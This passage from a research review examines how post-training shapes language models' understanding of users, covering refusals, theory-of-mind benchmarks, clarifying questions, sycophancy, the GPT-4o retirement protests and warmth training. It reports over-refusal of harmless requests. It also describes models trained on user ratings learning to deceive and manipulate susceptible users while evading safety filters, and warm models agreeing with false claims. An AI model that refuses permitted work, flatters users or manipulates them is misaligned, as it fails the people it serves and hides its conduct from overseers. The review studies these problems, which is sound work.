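Other results suggest that many of the models' own refusals depend more on the kind of request than on who it would help. Jordan tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 88 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the request would benefit others or the user. The model refused 75% of the requests that would benefit others and 76% of those that would benefit the user, a difference well within chance. Jordan also took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that models had sometimes refused, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models always answered 263 of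 the rewritten requests.

These results fit a cautious rule about what the model provides, but they do not prove that it identified the user's intention correctly. It might have taken the stated good purpose into account but given it little weight, since anyone can claim one. It might also have reasonably inferred that people who ask for instructions are more likely to act on the answer than people who ask for an explanation.

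Research on training suggests that mistaken refusals are a learned habit. In safety training, the example answers often begin by refusing and then give reasons. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that leaving out the statement of refusal and keeping the reasons led to fewer mistaken refusals, with no consistent loss of safety or general ability. If the models had simply been unable to understand harmless requests, removing that statement should not have helped much. Jordan also cites 2025 work which found that models represent refusal separately from their assessment of whether a request is harmful. A model could therefore refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless.

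On balance, a cautious rule or habit seems to explain many of these refusals better than a failure to understand the user. A more direct test would be to give a model the refused request in a new conversation and ask what the user most likely wants. If it answers that the user wants to close a frozen program, it understood the request and refused anyway, but if it answers that the user is planning to hurt someone, it misunderstood.

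## Using an understanding of the user in conversation

An assistant can work out what its user believes but fail to use that in its reply. For example, the traveler's assistant might recognize that she has the wrong departure time but only recommend a restaurant. Most of the evidence on such failures comes from studies of only post-trained models, so it doesn't show what post-training changed. The exception is research on clarifying questions, which points to preference tuning on data that favors immediate answers as a cause.

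### From stating a belief to using it

SimpleToM measures the gap between a model's ability to state what a character believes and its ability to use that belief. Its questions cover what a character knows, what the character will do, and whether the character acted reasonably. In one of its 1,147 stories, Mary buys a can of Pringles that has moldy chips in it. She couldn't see inside the can, so buying it was reasonable.

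Gu and colleagues asked models what characters knew, what they would do, and whether they had acted reasonably. Guessing would score 50% on each kind of question. GPT-4o mini scored 93% on knowledge, 41% on behavior, and 22% on reasonableness. GPT-5 scored above 95% on knowledge but at least 30 points lower on behavior. Of the 21 models, only o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, scored above 80% on behavior.

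A score of 22% is too low to come from guessing. The model usually judged Mary by what the reader knows rather than what she knew. But the correct answer is always that the character acted reasonably, so the score also depends on how readily a model criticizes people.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three post-trained models with 7 to 20 billion parameters to find out whether models lack the ability to use such knowledge or have the ability but fail to apply it. Llama 3.1 8B recognized what SimpleToM's characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behavior correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder of the character's mental state raised the behavior score to 63.2%, and adding a few steps of training on an answered question from a similar story raised it to 69.7%.

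Much of the failure was therefore recoverable without teaching the model anything new about people. But the reminder also makes the task easier, because the model no longer has to notice that Mary's knowledge matters. Answered examples have a different weakness, since they may teach the model which kind of option tends to be correct. When Saxena and colleagues put an answered question in Llama's prompt, its behavior score rose to 66.0%, but its score on judging whether people had acted reasonably fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. A model that had learned to take the character's point of view should have improved on both.

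The gap also varies between tests. On OpenToM, it ranged from almost nothing to 8.5 points. DynToM follows mental states as they change over several scenes. Even with a table of those states in the prompt, the best of the three models answered only 42% of the questions correctly, and Llama answered 22%, so the models seem to lack some of the reasoning this harder task requires.

None of this shows that post-training caused the gap between representing a belief and using it. The base models that Steele and colleagues tested also failed to use a belief they represented until a prompt broke the problem into steps. Without such a prompt, the instruction-tuned versions did better than the base models.

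### When the user asks for the wrong thing

The mistaken people in SimpleToM are story characters, but in *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) the user is mistaken. In one example, a program fails because it cannot find a package, and the user asks the assistant to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so following the instruction would not fix the error.

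The benchmark has 390 scenarios about software, teaching, culture and personal preferences. Ruan and colleagues describe the inference it requires in Bayesian terms:

P(belief | error, request, conversation) ∝ P(conversation | error, request, belief) × P(belief | error, request).

The last term measures how plausible a belief is given what the user saw and asked for. The term before it measures how well that belief explains the rest of the conversation. For example, if the user mentions installing the package yesterday in another window, it becomes more likely that the wrong environment is causing the confusion.

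The researchers asked models for a solution, telling them either just to help the user or to first infer the user's beliefs and background and then use them. The table gives the average solution score (out of 100) across the four subjects.

| Model | Asked only to help | Told to infer beliefs first | Told to infer beliefs, with ten earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
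| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |

All four models did better when told to consider the user's beliefs. Extra reasoning alone doesn't explain this, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 26.0 when told to think step by step. Models also did better when the researchers supplied the user's true beliefs and background, and worse when they supplied another user's.

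Part of the gain came from inferring the user's belief more accurately, rather than from making better use of what the model had already inferred. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45.6 when it described the user's belief in a separate call and 54.6 when it did so while preparing a solution. Even the higher score leaves much of the belief unexplained, which suggests that these models often fail at inferring the user's belief as well as at using it.

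The benchmark has no users whose beliefs are correct, so a model that distrusted every request would have an advantage. Telling a model to think about the user's beliefs encourages this distrust, because it hints that something is wrong with those beliefs. But distrusting every request would annoy a user who really did need to reinstall a package. Adding users with correct beliefs would control for this, as true-belief stories do in a false-belief test.

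The problem appears to be common in real conversations. Ruan and colleagues examined records of people working with coding agents and judged about 47% of the users' instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the task. The agents recognized the flaw and adapted to it in only 19.1% of those cases. They mostly followed the instruction literally or only asked for clarification. Because the study counts clarification as a failure, and a question is sometimes the right reply, the 19.1% figure understates how well the agents did.

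Post-training can improve how a model uses its understanding of the user. The team trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correctly describing the user's beliefs and background and for solving the problem. When the model had ten turns of conversation to draw on, its solution scores rose by 8 to 11 points in every subject, including culture, which the training data did not cover. In a software case, the original model accepted a developer's theory that the certificate paths were wrong, while the trained model found that the program wasn't passing on its security settings.

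### Higher test scores and better help

If belief tests measure something users need, raising a model's scores on them should make it more helpful. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. They prompted the models either to take the other person's perspective or to think ahead and reflect. They also fine-tuned both models on theory-of-mind stories, rewritten with the main character as "I", and trained Llama by reinforcement learning. All the methods raised scores on existing theory-of-mind tests.

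None of them significantly improved performance on tasks with a definite goal, such as mathematics, coding and editing documents with a simulated user. On one set of problems, the overall changes ranged from a loss of 1.76 points to a gain of 0.25. Fine-tuned Llama lost 6.55 points in physics, a significant drop.

GPT-4o did better at emotional support, where either prompting method raised its average rating in one set of counseling conversations from 7.37 to 7.58. The perspective-taking prompt also helped Llama, but fine-tuning and reinforcement learning lowered Llama's ratings for ethical conduct in both sets of conversations, by as much as 0.40, and its safety ratings in one set.

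Gong and colleagues had 100 participants talk through a personal problem, such as a job crisis, and rank replies from the different versions. The rankings showed no significant preference among the versions in either model family (p = 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama). Participants tested only emotional and personal conversations, so they did not judge the coding or mathematics help.

These results don't show that understanding users is useless. Fine-tuning on belief stories can teach shortcuts, so a higher test score may not mean a better understanding of people. Shortcuts are a weaker explanation for the prompting results, which probably depend on the choice of task. In BASIS, where similar prompting helped, every user holds a false belief that blocks the solution. A student who asks for help with an algebra problem may have no false belief that matters, so thinking about the student's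 mind would help an assistant little.

### How speakers check that they understand each other

People don't rely on inference alone to find out what someone means. They ask. Linguists call the knowledge and assumptions that speakers share their common ground, and the work of establishing it grounding. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, studied three acts that speakers use for this:

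- a clarifying question, which resolves a possible misunderstanding ("Do you mean tonight's flight?")
- an acknowledgment, which signals understanding ("I see")
- a follow-up question, which asks for more about what the other person said ("How long have you been feeling this way?")

The researchers took 300 conversations between people, in which one person was teaching, giving emotional support or asking for a donation. For each of that person's messages, they had GPT-3.5 write an alternative based on the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then labeled the grounding acts in both versions. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human messages to contain one. In the emotional support conversations, the people giving support asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages and clarifying questions in 3%. GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 11% of its messages and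 no clarifying questions.

More questions are not always better, since a speaker who asks one at every turn is tiresome. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also measured whether models used these acts at the same points as people, with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Telling GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary raised its rate of follow-up questions to 42%, well above the human rate, but raised its kappa for those questions only from 0.12 to 0.26.

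To find the cause, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with SFT and then DPO, and tested ten checkpoints from each stage. Agreement with people showed no trend during SFT but fell as DPO went on. The correlation between DPO training steps and agreement was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgments. Agreement also fell in Llama models tuned on feedback from real people, by 42.5% after DPO and 39.0% after RLHF. On average, those models used grounding acts 12.1% less often after DPO and 7.0% less often after RLHF.

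Those figures are stronger evidence about where models use grounding acts than about how often they use them. In the Mistral model, follow-up questions fell from 20% of messages before DPO to 16% after it, but acknowledgments rose from 12% to 19%. Clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, but both rates are too low for the change to mean much. So preference tuning didn't suppress every kind of grounding in this model, but it did make the model less likely to do what a person would have done at the same point in the conversation.

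### What happens in real conversations

Two years later, a partly overlapping team analyzed logs of real conversations in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025). The logs came from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models. Assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, and users in 6% of theirs. Users also made about 16 times as many follow-up requests as assistants did. In 45% of their turns, assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for.

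The 2% figure is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems, because the team also examined conversations in which a person secretly played the assistant, and that person asked for clarification in 2% of turns too. The rate at which users had to correct a misunderstanding is better evidence. They did so in 18% of their turns with the AI assistants and 3% with the human ones, though the tasks differed, so this comparison isn't exact either. Misunderstandings were also more likely after an earlier one. In WildChat, users were dealing with a misunderstanding in 12% of opening turns, and after one such turn, the chance that the next would be another was 30%.

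The researchers then built RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat, some of which call for a question from the assistant. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from chance. They almost always answered without asking anything, so they were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was.

RIFTS probably exaggerates the problem. One of its messages is "What causes tailbone pain?", and a model that lists the common causes without asking anything fails the item. The messages were selected using a small model trained to predict whether users would run into difficulty. Using a similar model to decide when Llama 3.1 8B should ask a question raised its score to 54%. This shows that Llama can ask questions when prompted to, but the prompts and the benchmark's answer key came from nearly the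 same source.

The study also does not show that post-training caused the habit. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues point out that models without instruction training already tend to carry out instructions, perhaps because so much web text has that form.

### Why a rater prefers an answer to a question

Preference tuning could strengthen this habit because raters usually judge one reply at a time. Suppose a user asks for "something quick for tonight", and the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that this means a recipe, a 30% chance that it means a film and a 20% chance that it means a train. If it guesses, it satisfies half of such users. If it asks, it can satisfy all of them one turn later, at the cost of a short delay. When a satisfied user is worth 1, asking is better over the whole conversation if

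cost of the delay < 1 − probability that the best guess is right.

Asking the user a question is worth almost any delay if the model's guess would be right only half of the time, but seldom worth it if the guess would be right 95% of the time. A rater who sees only the first reply sees the delay but not the benefit of asking, which is the right-hand side of the inequality, and so prefers a guess.

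The preference data that Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues used for the Mistral model fit this explanation. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones. The researchers suggest that people judging isolated replies agree most easily on accuracy, relevance and clarity, and so favor immediately relevant replies. The judge in this dataset was a language model, but it also judged isolated replies.

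If the explanation is right, rewarding what happens after the question should reverse the effect, and several experiments suggest that it does. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) reports that models trained on preferences over two turns did better than models trained on single replies, and could learn when a question was worth asking. According to *Let Me Clarify* (2026), the method simulates conversations with users, scores each clarifying question by the accuracy of the final answer it leads to, and trains the model with DPO. DPO reduced agreement with people in the Mistral model, but with different preferences it can also teach a model to ask clarifying questions.

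*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to ask users questions, but used no preference pairs. A Mistral model questioned a simulated user without being told the user's tastes. GPT-4 was told them and wrote an ideal answer. For each user and task, the researchers simulated ten conversations and kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable, then fine-tuned the model on it. After two rounds, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on 72% of tasks. The researchers also had to train the model on giving answers, because a version trained only on questions got worse at answering.

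Newer work shows that deciding when to stop asking questions is still difficult for models. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), models questioned a simulated user to recover details missing from the description of an image. Training made their questions more useful, but when they could choose how many to ask, they stopped too soon. Training with impatient users did not clearly improve their later performance with such users. *Let Me Clarify* (October 2026) still describes clarifying behavior as rare in practice.

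### "Do I believe that?"

Some assistants often fail to recognize that a user holds a false belief, even when the user has just stated it. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) gave 15 models statements of the form "I believe that X" and then asked "Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true. When X was false, the models were right 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% when the belief was a third person's.

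The team published a larger version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, with 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onward were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that…", accuracy fell for false beliefs by 1.6% in the newer models and 15.5% in the older ones.

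The newer models have little trouble attributing a simple false belief to Mary, but they have trouble when the user holds the false belief, and they tend to respond by correcting the error. Post-training is a plausible cause of this difficulty, since it teaches a model to respond to a user, whose errors it can then correct.

There is little evidence for that suspicion. Suzgun and colleagues mention instruction-following data only as a possible cause. Comparing older models with newer ones cannot test whether it is the cause, because their pretraining also differs. A base model might make the same mistake, since "I believe that X" often precedes a correction on internet forums. Comparing the probabilities that a base model and its post-trained version assign to "yes" and "no" would help settle the question.

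A follow-up study, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026), helps explain the failure. It tested ten post-trained models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I vaguely remember", accuracy was 50 points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "I believe", it was 28 points lower, and with "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher. This suggests that the models had not lost the ability to attribute beliefs to their users, since there is no obvious reason a lost ability would return when the user expressed doubt.

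They argue that the models were instead answering whether X is true. In a sample of the models' written reasoning about false claims, answers were right 25.1% of the time when the reasoning included fact-checking and 75.8% of the time when it didn't. Telling the models not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four phrases such as "I believe" and "I think". Telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%.

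The correct answer is always "yes", so an instruction that merely made the models more agreeable would also have raised the score. But the two instructions had opposite effects, as one would expect if fact-checking were interfering with the models' answers. If so, the models can report a user's belief but have a strong habit of correcting it.

The habit of correcting false beliefs is often helpful. A traveler who wrongly believes her flight leaves at six wants to hear that it leaves at four. The habit does harm when the belief itself matters, such as when a psychiatrist asks an assistant to record what a patient thinks. Nguyen and Salim warn that the instruction that stops unwanted corrections could also stop useful ones.

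### Knowing the user and telling them what they want to hear

A sycophantic model gives the user's view too much weight, which is the opposite of the error a model makes when it responds to "Do I believe that?" with a fact-check. But a model has to detect a view before it can flatter the person who holds it, so sycophancy is not simply a failure to understand the user.

Sycophancy may require very little understanding of the user, however, since a model can agree with a stated opinion just by repeating it. The increases in sycophancy in Olmo 3 after DPO and in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update therefore don't show that either model had a detailed picture of its users.

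A model can also go along with a user's mistake because it failed to detect it. In a BASIS scenario, a cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. InternLM suggested egg yolk or cornstarch to hold the mixture together, but didn't address whether the paste belonged in boiling water. GPT-5 explained the mistake and a better way to prepare the paste. Nothing in InternLM's reply shows that it detected the error and went along with it to please the cook, though the reply might look sycophantic.

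A 2024 experiment provides better evidence that training for approval can improve a model's ability to read its users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users who would reward them for it. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

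The model had to tell the two groups apart to do this, so it had not just lost its ability to model users. It learned the distinction because doing so helped it get good ratings. However, simulated users may show which group they belong to more clearly than real ones do, and sorting people into two groups is much easier than working out what one of them believes. The result is therefore evidence that a model can learn something about its users from their approval, but not that it learns a full or accurate picture of them.

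Safety measures did not reliably undo what the models had learned. Williams and colleagues added safety training and used another language model to filter out harmful replies. Both measures helped in some settings and backfired in others, and sometimes the manipulation only became subtler. A test of whether a model understands its users would not reveal this problem, because the most harmful models were the ones that had learned which users to target.

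## Empathy in the model's replies

People who say that a new chatbot understands them less well than the old one often mean that it has become less empathetic. That could mean that the model is worse at recognizing what they feel, that its replies express less concern, or that the replies feel less warm to them, but only recognition is a form of user modeling.

When a traveler tells her assistant that her day has been dreadful, a model that infers she is stressed, and perhaps in no state to check her messages, has recognized something about her. The reply "I'm sorry, that sounds exhausting" expresses concern, but a model could give it in response to any complaint without working out how the person feels. Whether she finds the reply warm depends partly on her, for example on whether she has seen the same words from the same assistant every day for a month.

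*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4's replies scored about 31% higher for empathy than replies written by people. The model's replies relied on flattery, emojis and generic reassurance, so high ratings need not reflect much insight into the other person. A GPT-4o user quoted by Fortune (2026) distinguished expression from feeling, writing that every model can say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

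### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, until GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o that day, then restored it for paying users within days because so many users had protested. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that 0.1% of users used the model each day and acknowledged that some of them preferred its "conversational style and warmth".

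Users had come to rely on ChatGPT for emotional support while GPT-4o was available. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) examined Reddit posts on ChatGPT's benefits and found that the share about mental health rose from 14% before GPT-4o's launch to 41% after. Many users blamed the change in tone on safety measures. According to Fortune, they objected to guardrails that detect possible health concerns and discourage close relationships with the chatbot.

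In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used a language model to classify 61,846 posts by protesters using the hashtag #keep4o, from 6,270 accounts. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count toward two categories. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% the style and quality of the replies, and 29% users' rights. Empathy was one of several qualities in the style and quality category, so the loss of empathy was only part of the complaint.

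Two other studies found grief and anger. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found signs of attachment in 27% of 1,482 posts from nine days in August 2025, and signs of dependence on the model for work or other tasks in 13%. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School in which the share of negative posts in ChatGPT forums rose from 20% to 33% after GPT-5 arrived. People who post about a change are more likely to have strong feelings about it, so these figures don't show how most users felt.

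### Fourteen scripted conversations

Keeman and Keeman tested whether newer models had become less empathetic. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship, each with ten messages from an imaginary user. The researchers ran every scenario five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 replies. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six dimensions.

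The table shows the average scores on four of the dimensions. The p-values are for differences among the three models.

| Dimension | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | <0.001 |
| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |

Empathy scores did not differ significantly. The newer models were better at detecting crises but worse at avoiding advice they should have left to a professional.

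The models differed much more in some scenarios than they did on average. When a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm described distress, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a scenario about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini 7.64.

The empathy score covers how well a reply attunes to the user's emotions, validates them and reflects them back. A judge can assess these only from the words of the reply, so the score mostly measures expressed concern. The crisis detection score comes closer to measuring whether a model recognizes a feeling, and the newest model did best on it. But that score also rewards an appropriate response to the crisis, such as directing the user to help. A model that did this at the slightest hint of distress might score well without understanding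 people any better, and the researchers don't report a false alarm rate.

### What the comparison leaves out

The most serious problem is that the study probably did not test the GPT-4o that people missed. Keeman and Keeman used a fixed version from August 2024, and OpenAI kept changing the model in ChatGPT after that. Wu notes that OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the later ChatGPT version. OpenAI had offered it to developers under a name that always pointed to the latest update, but withdrew it on February 17, 2026, so outside researchers cannot simply repeat the test on that version.

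GPT-5-mini is also a poor match as the replacement, because it is a small model and most ChatGPT use had moved to GPT-5.2 by the time GPT-4o retired. The study included o4-mini only because of a configuration error. Small models may be better or worse than full-sized ones at picking up on subtle feelings, so these results are limited evidence about a whole generation of models.

The researchers also instructed every model to "Be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations," which they describe as a minimal prompt that shows each model's default behavior. But if one model is warm without being asked and another only on request, the instruction hides the difference that users were complaining about.

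The median conversation scored 9 for empathy in all three models, close enough to the maximum to leave little room to distinguish a competent reply from an exceptional one. GPT-5-mini scored 0.10 points higher than GPT-4o, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.13 to 0.33 if the conversations are treated as independent. A substantial fall in the score is therefore unlikely, but the scale may not measure what users noticed. The 70 conversations per model are repeated runs of the same 14 scripts, so the results may not hold for other emotional conversations.

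Michael Keeman, the first author, founded the company that develops and operates the scoring tool, EmpathyC. The researchers disclose this and say that no AI provider was involved. The result contradicted their expectation that GPT-4o would score higher on empathy. Still, their conclusion that a single empathy score is not enough favors a product that scores six dimensions. More importantly, they had not yet compared the tool's scores with those of human experts. They cite other research in which apologetic wording strongly swayed AI judges of safety. A judge with that weakness could give high marks for stock phrases of concern.

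The imaginary users followed a script, so they could not react to the model's replies. A real person who finds a reply cold may change the subject or stop confiding in the model. Sending every model the same messages makes the models easier to compare, but it also removes one of the main ways a lack of empathy would do harm.

Finally, the study cannot isolate the effect of safety tuning, because the models differ in size, training data and many other respects. The researchers also tested the August 7, 2025 version of GPT-5-mini, which predates some of the changes that users blamed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an October 3 update that trained GPT-5 Instant to detect and respond to distress, and a rule added later that month against encouraging emotional reliance, but neither can explain the scores in the table. To test whether those measures made ChatGPT less empathetic, a study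 would have to compare versions from before and after them.

### Losing something the scores don't measure

Even if the empathy scores are right, users could have lost a relationship they valued, as a patient can when a therapist retires, even if the replacement is just as skilled. The judge saw ten exchanges with an imaginary person, while many users had talked to GPT-4o for months. One of them wrote, in a post quoted by Lai, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

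If attachment to a familiar model explains part of the protests over GPT-4o, people should also be upset to lose models that never had its reputation for warmth. After OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, that model's fans called the change painful and the replacement inferior, according to Blake (2026) in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*. This is only one case, and the replacement may have been worse for their purposes, but their reaction makes it harder to attribute the earlier protests entirely to a special quality in GPT-4o.

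Users may also have noticed changes in the service that tests of individual models would not detect. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Someone talking to GPT-4o might have noticed the tone change just when they became upset, which could have felt like a rejection even if both models had scored 9 for empathy.

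Keeman and Keeman suggest instead that people judge experiences largely by their most intense moments, and that GPT-4o's more variable replies may have produced more moments of striking insight. Their data give this little support. The standard deviation of the empathy scores was only slightly larger for GPT-4o (0.73) than for GPT-5-mini (0.63), and it was largest for o4-mini (0.81), which inspired no comparable campaign. They attribute the lack of a campaign to how few people used o4-mini for personal conversation. GPT-4o did vary much more in crisis detection, but that variation includes its failures to notice danger.

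They also suggest that users took GPT-4o's caution about medical advice as a sign of care. If so, one kind of safety behavior made the model feel warmer, though many protesters thought guardrails had made its successors colder. Both could be true, since users may hear concern in a suggestion to ask their doctor but feel accused by an unexpected warning about emotional reliance.

The users' diagnosis may still be wrong. They are the best judges of whether a reply felt warm to them, but that feeling is weak evidence of how accurately the model recognized their emotions. A blind trial could help separate warmth from accuracy. People who miss the old model would talk to it and the new one without knowing which was which, rate the warmth of the replies, and report what they had been feeling. The researchers would then ask each model to infer the user's feelings and check its answers against those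 reports.

### Training for warmth

Training a model to give warmer replies may make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five post-trained models to be warmer: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content, then used SFT to train the models to write similar replies.

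They define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions, which is close to how warm users feel the replies are. Their main measure, however, is calculated from the text. It uses GPT-2, an older language model, to compare how likely a reply is after phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". Human raters confirmed that the trained models' replies seemed warmer.

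Before the training, the models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the model and test. The table shows the average increase.

| Test | What it covers | Increase in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Requests to promote conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

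Across all four tests, warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is therefore a poor summary of the effect on ordinary questions. The effect was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 5.2 points when it expressed admiration for or deference to the model.

The warm models were also more sycophantic. When the user suggested a wrong answer, their error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models', compared with about 7 points higher when the user suggested nothing. So only about 4 of the 11 points reflect a greater tendency to go along with the user. In one of the researchers' examples, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

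Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran a control. They rewrote the same replies in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and trained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates rose by as much as 3 points and fell by as much as 13. They made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. The earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), ran this control on only two models and reported a figure of about 90%. Adding GPT-4o therefore made the result less consistent but did not change its direction.

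This is good evidence that the style of the training replies mattered. It is less certain that warmth itself caused the errors, because the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked the content of only 50 rewritten messages, so the warm versions could have dropped some facts or caveats. The warm models' answers were also shorter than the original models', though adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Telling three of the models to be warm, without training them on rewritten replies, also tended to reduce accuracy. This supports a role for warmth, though the reduction was smaller and less consistent.

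The models showed no general damage. Their scores on knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed, except for the smaller Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

The warm models still seem to detect users' feelings, since they made more mistakes when a user mentioned being sad. This could, however, be a shallow reaction to a sad phrase. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test how accurately the warm or cold models recognized emotions, so the experiment shows that expressed warmth can reduce accuracy, but not how it affects the model's picture of the user.

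A developer might avoid this problem by training on replies that are both warm and honest. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest learning from how skilled therapists disagree with clients, but did not test this. A reply such as "I can see why you'd want a proper dinner after a day like that, but your flight now leaves at four" would both comfort and correct the traveler.

### Informing and pleasing as separate goals

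*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* estimates separately how much weight a model gives to informing people and to pleasing them, using a mathematical model that psychologists developed to explain polite speech. Suppose a friend asks what you thought of her cake, and you would give it one star out of five. The chance that you choose a particular phrase is

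P(phrase) ∝ exp(α × (w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression)).

Information is the logarithm of the probability that she works out your true opinion from the phrase. Kindness is the number of stars she will think you gave the cake. Impression is how clearly the phrase conveys the balance between honesty and kindness you want her to see in you. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure how much each goal matters to you, and α measures how consistently you choose the best phrase.

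In a hypothetical case, "terrible" gives her an 80% chance of guessing one star and leaves her expecting 1.2 stars on average, while "not amazing" gives her a 30% chance and leaves her expecting 2.2. "Terrible" therefore scores 0.98 higher on information, and "not amazing" scores 1 higher on kindness. If impression is ignored, a speaker who weights information at 0.7 and kindness at 0.3 would favor "terrible", and one with the weights reversed would favor "not amazing".

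The researchers gave language models stories like this, each with a rating of one to five stars and eight phrases to choose from. They then inferred the weights on the speaker's goals that best explained the choices. A speaker might call a cake "not amazing" for several reasons, so distinguishing the goals requires comparing replies across good and bad cakes.

Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI shifted as expected when told which goal to pursue. When instructed to make the listener feel good rather than to inform, they put less weight on information and more on the impression they made, while their weight on kindness itself stayed low. They also aimed to come across as kind rather than informative. The researchers propose this combination as a signature of sycophancy, in which a speaker puts more effort into seeming kind than into either informing people or making them feel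 better. In its empathetic replies, such a model pursues the user's feeling of warmth for its own sake.

The team ran preference tuning on two small instruct models, from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, to see when the balance changes. They used two sets of preferences and two training methods, for eight combinations in all, and estimated the weights at regular intervals. The balance shifted most in the first quarter of training and relatively little after that, so a developer who tests only the finished model will find out about a shift long after it happened.

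The direction of the change depended on the preference dataset. UltraFeedback, an artificial dataset designed to reward truthfulness and following instructions, led to more weight on information, while HH-RLHF, a set of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, led to more weight on kindness. But the starting model mattered more than the dataset or the method, and the Qwen models kept a higher weight on information than the Llama models throughout.

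So preference tuning does not always push a model toward pleasing people at the expense of informing them. But these runs began with instruct models, which were already trained as assistants. Repeating the measurements on a base model and on checkpoints from its first round of post-training would show how the balance between pleasing and informing changes as the model becomes an assistant, which may be when it changes most.
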